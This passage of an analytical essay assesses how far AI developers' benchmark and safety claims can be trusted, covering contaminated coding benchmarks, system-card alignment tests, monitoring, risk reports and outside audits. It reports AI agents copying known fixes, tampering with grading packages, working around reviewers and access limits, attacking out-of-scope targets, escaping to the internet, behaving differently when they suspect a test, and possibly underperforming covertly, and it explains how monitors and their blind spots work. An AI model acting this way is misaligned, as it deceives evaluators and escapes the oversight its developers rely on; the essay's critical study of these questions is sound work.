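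The size of the effect is in dispute. Singh and colleagues report their simulation's result inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena, the company behind the Arena, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation rests on an arbitrary choice of variance. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new users vote on the released model. It also points out that the two identical copies had overlapping intervals.

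LMArena is right about the size of the gain, because chance can't produce 100 points at these levels of precision. A gain that large would require real differences in how much voters like the variants, and choosing the best variant is then ordinary product development. But the overlapping intervals support Singh and colleagues' main point, because a developer who can choose between two results that differ only by luck will choose the higher one. Willison similarly complained that the Arena's first reply stressed that only the released model's score appears and did not address the selection behind it.

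New votes also arrive too late to affect launch-day headlines. LMArena plans to label a score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer tested more than ten variants in parallel. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its models there.

### Leaked answers

A model can also score high because it was trained on the answers. The best-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, which draws its tasks from public software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI reported using GPT-5 to test whether models from three developers, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, had memorized the tasks. GPT-5 could question each model for up to 15 turns per task, and another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. For some tasks, all three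 models could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement.

A model may recall an answer when questioned without having used it during the test, but OpenAI also had some evidence of such use. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered which software version had introduced that parameter. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6 points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

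When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's checks found fewer signs that models had memorised answers to the newer test. But its tasks also come from public projects, so a model with internet access can look up how the project's programmers solved the problem.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often a model looks up a known fix. Jain works at Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own models. Cursor had an AI auditor read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the web and sometimes from the project's stored history. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, a result the company had no commercial reason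 to publish. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

The share of copied answers overstates how much the score depends on copying. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes involved retrieval, those successes account for about 55 points of its score, but the score fell only 14 points without retrieval. The model could apparently have solved about three-quarters of the copied tasks without copying.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a leading model had copied reference solutions word for word on 351 tasks. After the researchers blocked access to the code-hosting site GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks.

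Anthropic's own score for Opus 4.8 was 69.2%, according to Code Newsletter's *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 4.8, ElevenLabs drops Dubbing v2*. Both of Cursor's results were higher, so in this case the developer published the more cautious number. An outsider who ran the test without restrictions would have overstated the model's ability.

Leaked solutions can change rankings as well as scores. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index because some models had copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that with a replacement test, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, at 73.

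Blocking the internet does not completely solve the problem. Dan and colleagues found that some agents without web access tampered with the software packages used for grading. The researchers now grade each answer on a clean copy of the system.

An agent can succeed undeservedly without cheating. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes one agent that copied a published test file and another that fitted its output to a leaked part of the answer, but also a case caused by a mismatch between the task and its grading rules.

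### Faulty tests

Leaked answers raise scores, while mistakes in the tests more often lower them. OpenAI's February audit covered 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had trouble with, but it means that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks (about 82) were faulty.

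In July 2026 OpenAI published a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. In one task, the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation it had made five months earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider's audit of the full set, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. The auditor had reported the problem to the maintainers and got no reply.

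Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, have since repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). Of those, 223 needed changes only to their grading files, so fewer than 66% of the tasks had wrong instructions. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. The old benchmark understated the leading models' performance.

On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to the change log, it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12.

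Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors small but critical and reports that all scores rose after the corrections, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the three easier tiers and 88% on the hardest. The errors had made every model look worse at mathematics than it was, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. The errors can't explain the o3 gap by themselves, since OpenAI and Epoch AI both used the old answers.

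Developers may keep citing a benchmark after someone finds errors in it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it reviewed in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the test's 2025 mentions in launch announcements came after that report.

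A benchmark with correct answers can still measure the wrong thing. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, reports that software project maintainers reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests and would have rejected roughly half. METR notes that the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would, so the result does not show a fixed limit on their ability. But a 60% score on the benchmark does not mean that a model can handle 60% of real software problems.

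*Measuring what Matters* (2025) examines this problem of construct validity in a systematic review of 445 benchmark articles from leading AI conferences. The reviewers found weaknesses in how the articles defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The review covers the design of research benchmarks, many of which never appear in a launch post, so it doesn't measure how often developers' claims are wrong.

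The popular benchmarks have similar weaknesses, however. Baack and colleagues studied five widely cited tests of general knowledge and reasoning and found that none defines the difference between the two. GPQA Diamond is one of the five. Its creators built it for experiments on how people can supervise AI systems whose answers they can't easily check, and 90% of its questions are about chemistry and physics. A developer's GPQA Diamond score can hold up in a rerun and still be weak evidence for a claim about general reasoning.

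### Honest difference or misrepresentation?

The size of the gap between a published score and an outside test result is a poor guide to the developer's motive. About three-quarters of GPT-5.4 mini's 16-point gap came from the harness, which also explained much of the difference between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. A much smaller gap can come from deliberately choosing the luckiest variant.

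The simplest check is to rerun the test with the developer's stated settings. If this reproduces the published score, as it roughly did for CAIS, the discrepancy came from a difference in method. If the developer has not disclosed enough for anyone to try, outsiders can't tell whether the score is honest, and the developer should not get the benefit of the doubt.

It also matters whether customers can use the model that earned the score and, if they can't, where the developer says so. A developer can honestly publish a score from a version customers can't use, but if it puts the score in a headline and the difference in small print, it is relying on most readers to miss the difference.

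Honest differences in method should sometimes make a developer's published score lower than the independent one, as with Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. If a developer's scores are nearly always higher across many results, either its harness consistently suits its models better or it is choosing its best results. Rerunning the tests in the developer's harness would show which.

Selective reporting is the hardest problem to detect from outside, because the evidence is in the results the developer did not publish. A dated log of every variant and run would expose it, as would announcing the tests and the model version in advance, much as medical researchers register their trials.

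A developer that publishes a benchmark score before anyone has found that the test answers leaked has made a mistake, but one that has seen the model copying those answers in the transcripts and publishes the score without saying so has misled its readers.

By these standards, o3's result looks genuine, but OpenAI seems to have announced it too early, for a system it did not go on to sell. Llama 4 Maverick is the strongest case for misrepresentation. The version on the leaderboard differed from the downloadable one, the disclosure was easy to miss, and Meta had tested 27 variants beforehand. The only evidence of intent is LeCun's second-hand account, though Meta's internal records could supply more. The launch claim was deceptive if Meta never planned to release the chat version and submitted it only for the ranking, but careless if the team expected to release that version and changed its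 plans.

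## What evidence do developers give that a model is safe?

A benchmark score can show that a model is able to do something, because the model did it. Most safety claims require more inference, because they are about what a model won't do, including in situations nobody has tested. Developers publish most of their safety evidence in system cards, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains nearly every kind of evidence they use.

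### Harmful answers and wrongful refusals

The simplest safety test gives a model requests that it should decline or handle with care, and counts how often it does so. For Astra, OpenAI used conversations that resemble difficult cases from real use and counted a response as safe if its own policies allowed it. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so OpenAI also measured refusals of harmless requests. It reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures.

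Wrongful refusals make a model less useful. OpenAI left Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three life-science benchmarks in its launch table because the two models refused most of the questions.

A model with a good refusal rate can still contribute to harm, because the rate measures how well its answers follow a written policy, usually one answer at a time. Someone can split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions, and every answer would count as safe. OpenAI partly addresses this by testing models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent.

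The choice of test cases also tends to favour the newer model. OpenAI built its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two equally safe models each mishandle 5% of conversations, and half of those conversations are the same. On a test made up of the older model's failures, the older model fails every time and the newer one only half the time, so the newer one looks twice as safe. OpenAI warns that its error rates don't represent normal traffic, but still presents the comparison between models as informative. Its jailbreak prompts, written to defeat earlier GPT models, have the same bias. So does its test of factual errors, which uses conversations that users of earlier models had flagged.

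### Attack success rates

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusal training. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. Testers try many of these attacks and report the share that succeed.

OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded with 3.77% of its prompt injections against Sol and 0.21% against Astra, an 18-fold improvement. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks of its own and estimated a 27.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Sol and an 8.5% chance against Astra, a threefold improvement. The two measures count attempts differently, but Astra may also have learned to resist GPT-Red better than it resists other attackers, because OpenAI uses GPT-Red to train its models.

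A small success rate per attempt also adds up over many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but attackers also learn from their failures. A measured success rate shows what the tested attackers could do, and more skilled or patient attackers may do better.

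### Tests that a dangerous ability is absent

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. To argue that Astra was below Critical in biology, OpenAI gave it four tests in which it had to predict the results of laboratory experiments. Astra fell short of the threshold in all four. Its closest result was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Sol scored 0.529 on the same test.

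Failing the tests shows that Astra lacks the ability only if any model with the ability would pass them and Astra was performing as well as it could. Neither condition is certain. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and set those for the three new tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. In a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, one of four tests for the High threshold, Astra scored 63.3%, below the 80% mark. To be cautious, OpenAI counts refusals as correct, which raises the score to 90%. Astra scored above the mark on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated it as High.

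A low score can also come from a badly designed test. In one test, which OpenAI has now retired, models had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target. Sol scored 7.6% and Astra 0.0%, although a model that knew only one protein would bind could score about 20% by guessing. OpenAI had not told the models how many would bind, so they probably chose the wrong number of proteins. Some interim versions worked out the number from the name of a setting in the test environment.

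Astra reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, so OpenAI could no longer argue that the model lacked the ability. It had to argue that its safeguards would stop people from misusing this ability and that the model would not misuse it on its own.

### What supports "most aligned"

In its September 2026 launch post, OpenAI called Astra both "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and "our most aligned model". Only one test in the post's alignment table includes rival companies' models. In that test, which uses computer tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke misbehaviour, Astra caused an unintended outcome in 2.4% of tasks, compared with 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. This is decent evidence about careless computer use, but weak evidence that Astra is the most aligned model in the world.

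There is much more evidence for the claim about OpenAI's own models. The table shows how often Sol and Astra misbehaved in tests reported in the launch post and the system card. OpenAI designed all the tests except the last, which comes from the safety lab Apollo Research.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a forbidden target during a nearly impossible hacking task (the honeypot test) | 48.2% (post), 55.4% (card) | 0% |
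| Tries to get around a reviewer that blocked its command | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Follows improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Misstates its own abilities | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Does something seriously objectionable in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsifies data labels in a research task | 36% | 0.17% |

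Astra did better in every row, and most of the gaps are too large to be due to chance. OpenAI wrote two of the tests, on blocked commands and on warnings, after Astra's training had finished, so the model could not have trained on them. But the only other OpenAI model in the launch post's alignment table is Sol, which is a weak standard. In the workplace test, the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra misbehaved less often than Sol (13.5% against 18.8%). The claim that Astra is "our most aligned model" therefore rests partly on the assumption that no older model would have done better.

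Reported rates also depend on which runs are counted. The card's 5% figure for blocked commands includes every run in which Sol retried a similar command. The launch post gives 0.29% for Sol, apparently because it counts only the runs in which Sol exploited a gap in the reviewer's configuration. In this case, the post's figure made Astra's improvement look smaller than it was.

The test with replayed coding tasks is the most informative because it uses ordinary work instead of traps. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra and Sol each redo that step while another AI imitated the tools. A monitor then graded how serious any misbehaviour was. Astra received 34 flags for acts that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking, and Sol received 73. The 95% interval for the reduction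 runs from about 30% to 69%, so "roughly half" is a fair summary. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

The test's weak point is the monitor, which relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is shorter than Sol's and less likely to contain incriminating information. If the monitor were only 47% as likely to catch Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's, the two models would in fact be equally misaligned. A detection gap that large is unlikely for blatant acts such as deleting data, which a monitor can recognise from the action alone, but it is harder to rule out for subtler ones.

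### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed such suspicion 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI removed the tasks where either model had expressed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is useful but catches only suspicions that the model wrote down.

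Apollo was more cautious about its own result, the 0.17% in the table. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the challenge. In some runs it invented identities to get malicious code accepted into open-source projects. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake,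 the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks.

AISI's result shows the problem with the honeypot test's construct validity. Both tests measure whether Astra stays within its authorised limits when a hacking task is too hard. Astra crossed them in 0% of OpenAI's runs and 12% of AISI's. OpenAI had planted two forbidden services, while AISI simulated a whole internet. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra went out of bounds in only 2 of 500 runs. The honeypot result therefore supports the claim that Astra left two planted services alone, but not the broader claim that it stays within its authorised scope. OpenAI itself says that the result provides limited evidence about other tasks.

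OpenAI rightly likens tests in which a model reasons about being graded or monitored to contaminated benchmarks. The score may be accurate, but nobody can tell how much of it would carry over to real use.

### When test results change a release

Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

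OpenAI's decision to delay a product over a test result makes its alignment tests more credible, because the delay went against its commercial interest. It also shows that alignment can get worse from one version to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, only roughly matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, so the standard in practice may be that a new model is not much worse than the last one released. That is easier to meet than an absolute standard.

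### Monitoring and tests of safeguards

Developers also monitor what their models do inside the company. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system that OpenAI expanded in August. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes and estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

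Monitoring covers a model's real work, including situations that no test designer thought of. But the number of alerts depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. Without an estimate of how often the monitor misses misbehaviour, a month with few alerts could mean that the model is safe or that the monitor is missing problems. Developers can estimate the miss rate by planting known misbehaviour, as OpenAI does in some of its tests.

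OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident in which its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the new monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' escape, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI already knew about the attack when it improved the monitor. An incident in September is better evidence, though a single success doesn't establish a detection rate. A model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet, and the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, without anyone knowing in advance what to look for.

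Safeguards need their own tests, because a safeguard that helps one model may do little for another. By default, OpenAI gives its computer-using agents a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. In the workplace test, OpenAI found that this policy cut Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra's rate of leaking data did not improve (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it).

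An emergency stop is easier to test than most safeguards because engineers can trigger it whenever they like. OpenAI's version, called Control Room, can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. *The Insider*'s "OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель" explains that the software running each model must get permission from Control Room before it produces an answer. The delay comes from storing permissions for a short time. If Control Room fails, the models stop. The stop still depends on a person or a monitor detecting a problem.

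### Anthropic's argument that the risk is "low"

None of these tests is enough on its own to judge whether a model is safe. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic tried to reach a judgment by combining such evidence. In the section on misalignment, it assesses whether a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. The section covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model as of July 15, 2026.

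Anthropic lists eight routes to such harm, including sabotage of safety research, poisoned training data for future models, and a model copying itself to outside computers. It then separates misalignment that it has already observed from severe misalignment that it might have missed. The missed kind could be pervasive, appearing across many situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in some. For each kind, the risk is roughly a product:

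risk = probability that the misalignment exists × harm it would be expected to cause × probability that nothing stops the harm

Anthropic rates these factors in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Exists? | Expected harm | Goes unstopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already observed | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low (rated together with harm) | Low (rated together with existence) | Low |

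Most of the table depends on the premise that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic uses this term for the ability to undermine its oversight without leaving evidence. If the premise is true, not having seen severe misalignment is a good reason to believe there is none, but otherwise it is weak evidence.

Anthropic gives three reasons for thinking pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It saw none in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways. When it deliberately trained a model to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to spot. It also considers its alignment tests reliable even when a model recognises them as tests. Its argument about context-dependent misalignment is similar but weaker, because rarer behaviour is harder to find. For this kind of misalignment, Anthropic also relies on the models' limited capabilities, since a model would have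 to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe.

The argument about stopping harm is that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, some of them would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then respond. If a monitor catches 20% of attempts, the chance that it catches at least one of 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. But if the model can tell where the monitors are and acts only elsewhere, the chance is close to zero however many attempts it makes. So this argument also depends on the premise about covert capabilities.

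The shared premise makes the overall risk larger than the separate ratings suggest. Suppose, hypothetically, that three lines of defence each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that the model has strong covert capabilities, and these would defeat all three defences, the chance of total failure is at least 5%, or 50 times higher.

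Anthropic raised its rating of this kind of risk from "very low" in earlier reports to "low" in August. The new rating fits the argument better, since only one entry in the table is "very low" and one of the argument's supports had weakened. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic said it was less confident that severe misalignment would appear only if someone trained a model to have it. Anthropic had also not yet reviewed the records of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 at AISI.

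Words such as "low" remain vague, however. If "low" means 10%, two low factors multiply to 1%, and if it means 1%, they multiply to 0.01%. Readers can follow the structure of the argument but can't tell what probability Anthropic means. The argument that the eight routes cover all the important ones is even weaker, because it rests largely on Anthropic not having thought of others.

Writing the premises down lets outsiders challenge them one at a time, as METR did in October. The premise about test recognition already looks weaker than it did in August, because Anthropic's November models often said they suspected they were being tested.

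### OpenAI's safety cases

Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

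The guidelines require evidence about training that discourages misbehaviour, containment of the model, and live monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they also call for developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set the levels of recognition at which further work must stop. In September the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

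According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI also specified that a colleague writes a dissenting report looking for holes in the safety case, and that the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to have a plan ready for pausing every affected run.

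In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage from research to public release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI now wants stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, even though this slows releases. The Insider reports that any research task in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case.

Anthropic's risk report presents an argument, so readers can see which premise its conclusion depends on most. OpenAI's guidelines describe a procedure, which shows who can stop a training run but not why they would let a particular one continue. The dissenting report and the vetoes are good ideas, but the people who hold the vetoes work for the company that wants the model.

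The claims that OpenAI has asked Apollo to assess suggest what its argument would look like. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four of them:

- Training did not give models an incentive to work against their developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The fourth claim serves the same purpose as Anthropic's premise about covert capabilities, because the second and third mean little if a model can hide what it is doing. Astra's results also cast the most doubt on this claim. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quotes OpenAI's admission that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". That finding comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows that Astra can do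 this, not that it tends to. OpenAI says it will not let its ability to monitor models decline further, past a certain limit, unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it has not said what the limit is.

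## How far can outsiders check safety claims?

A reader checking the safety evidence in a system card usually has only the published documents, which rarely contain enough to confirm or refute a claim. A few research organisations have also seen internal company information, on terms the companies set.

### Checking from public documents

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury designed a six-part rubric to test whether a reader could verify a developer's claim using only what the developer had released with it. Of 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, only 21% passed. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and a lack of access to the material behind it. For example, OpenAI's phrase "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" would fail on wording alone.

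The 21% figure is rough. It represents about 13 of 61 claims, and even if those 61 were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 13% to 33%. Claims from the same document also tend to fail together, because if a developer doesn't describe its test setup, every score in the document is hard to check. The audit covers only about five claims per developer, too few to show which companies do better.

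Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. They came from 68 model cards (short documents that accompany models on the Hugging Face platform) and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same tests on many models. Mahule graded each claim on a three-point scale based on the policy principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Overall, 38.1% of the claims were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Of the safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated.

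Mahule's overall figure of 38.1% has a 95% interval of 33.5% to 42.8%, which accounts only for chance in which claims were sampled. Each audit has a single author and uses a home-made scale, so another grader might have judged the same claims differently. The HELM reports come from outside testers, so the 38.1% doesn't describe developers alone. Neither audit found that the unsupported claims were false.

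The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how much large developers disclose about their models and practices. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average score was 40 out of 100. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for information about the model itself, and no developer adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

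The index scores vague answers strictly. OpenAI had said that the training data for o3 came from the public internet, outside partners, users and human trainers, but Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the company no points for explaining how it acquired the data. The index measures disclosure, so a high score would not mean that a model is safe, and much of what the index covers has little to do with safety tests. Its finding on overlap is the most relevant to safety claims, because it means outsiders cannot check for contamination.

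Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the claims with the most serious consequences are the hardest to reproduce. Developers often use public questions for general knowledge tests, but when they report that outside experts found their model gave no dangerous help with biological weapons, they almost never publish the experts' protocol or the reason for choosing the threshold. This ranking is the researchers' judgement, though Mahule's lower figures for safety claims are consistent with it. Some of the secrecy is sensible, because the questions in a weapons test could help someone build a weapon, but it means readers have to take the result on trust.

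### Testing models before release

Outsiders can learn more by testing the model themselves, ideally before its release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, OpenAI listed the US and UK government safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its outside testers. Another company chose not to name the organisations it had worked with. That answer, like Anthropic's reference to an unnamed security firm, gives outsiders little evidence beyond the company's own word.

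Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models with their own methods. For GPT-5, the teams examined long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. This access shows how a model behaves during the test, but not how the company trained it, what earlier versions did, or how staff use it internally.

METR's first Frontier Risk Report covers the risk that AI agents might intentionally cause harm inside an AI company. According to METR (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but had no control over the text.

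One assessor examining four companies can apply the same standard to all of them, which readers don't get from the companies' separate system cards. But METR's work at Anthropic shows how much it matters if a company can veto the evidence, even when it can't veto the conclusions, because readers may then get a conclusion without the facts they need to dispute it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

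From August 2025, a small METR team examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a review of it by another internal team, sample data from its alignment tests, and its evidence that Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that training had not silently reduced any relevant ability and that METR could read the model's raw reasoning.

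Anthropic first answered one of these questions by saying that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Under such pressure, a model may learn to write reasoning its trainers approve of and leave out what a monitor needs to see. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, which no reader of the public version could have discovered. The company then revised parts of the report.

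METR had to take other answers on trust, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, to see whether their accounts matched, but had managed only one interview by the time it published. If one in ten knowledgeable employees would have contradicted an answer, interviewing one at random would reveal this 10% of the time, and interviewing 20 would reveal it 88% of the time.

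Anthropic redacted small parts of the public report, mostly about how it trains models and filters data, and marked each redaction. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and judged the redactions reasonable, since the details would plausibly have helped competitors and added little to public understanding. Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, and changed nothing.

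METR agreed that the risk was very low. It was less sure that Anthropic's alignment tests would reveal misbehaviour if Opus 4 recognised them as tests, but it considered the model too limited for this to create much risk.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again accepted that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it found several supporting arguments weak without more analysis, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence doesn't exist when a developer decides whether a model is safe enough to launch.

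In May, METR was more critical of another section of Anthropic's February risk report, the one on the risk of AI automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the report did not adequately support its verdict of very low risk. The survey's sample was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the verdict based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field supported it.

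METR's October review covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, whose argument depends on the models having no strong covert capabilities. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarized the review as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR had the impression that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

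METR agreed with Anthropic all four times that year that the risk was low, but it relied less and less on Anthropic's arguments. By October, its agreement depended largely on the limits of current models, a reason that will lose force as models improve. Readers who saw only the verdicts would have missed this change.

### An investigation that the public can't repeat

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff also investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's report, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026), describes interviews and access to internal data on training, computing use, unreleased models' test results and forecasts for future models. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

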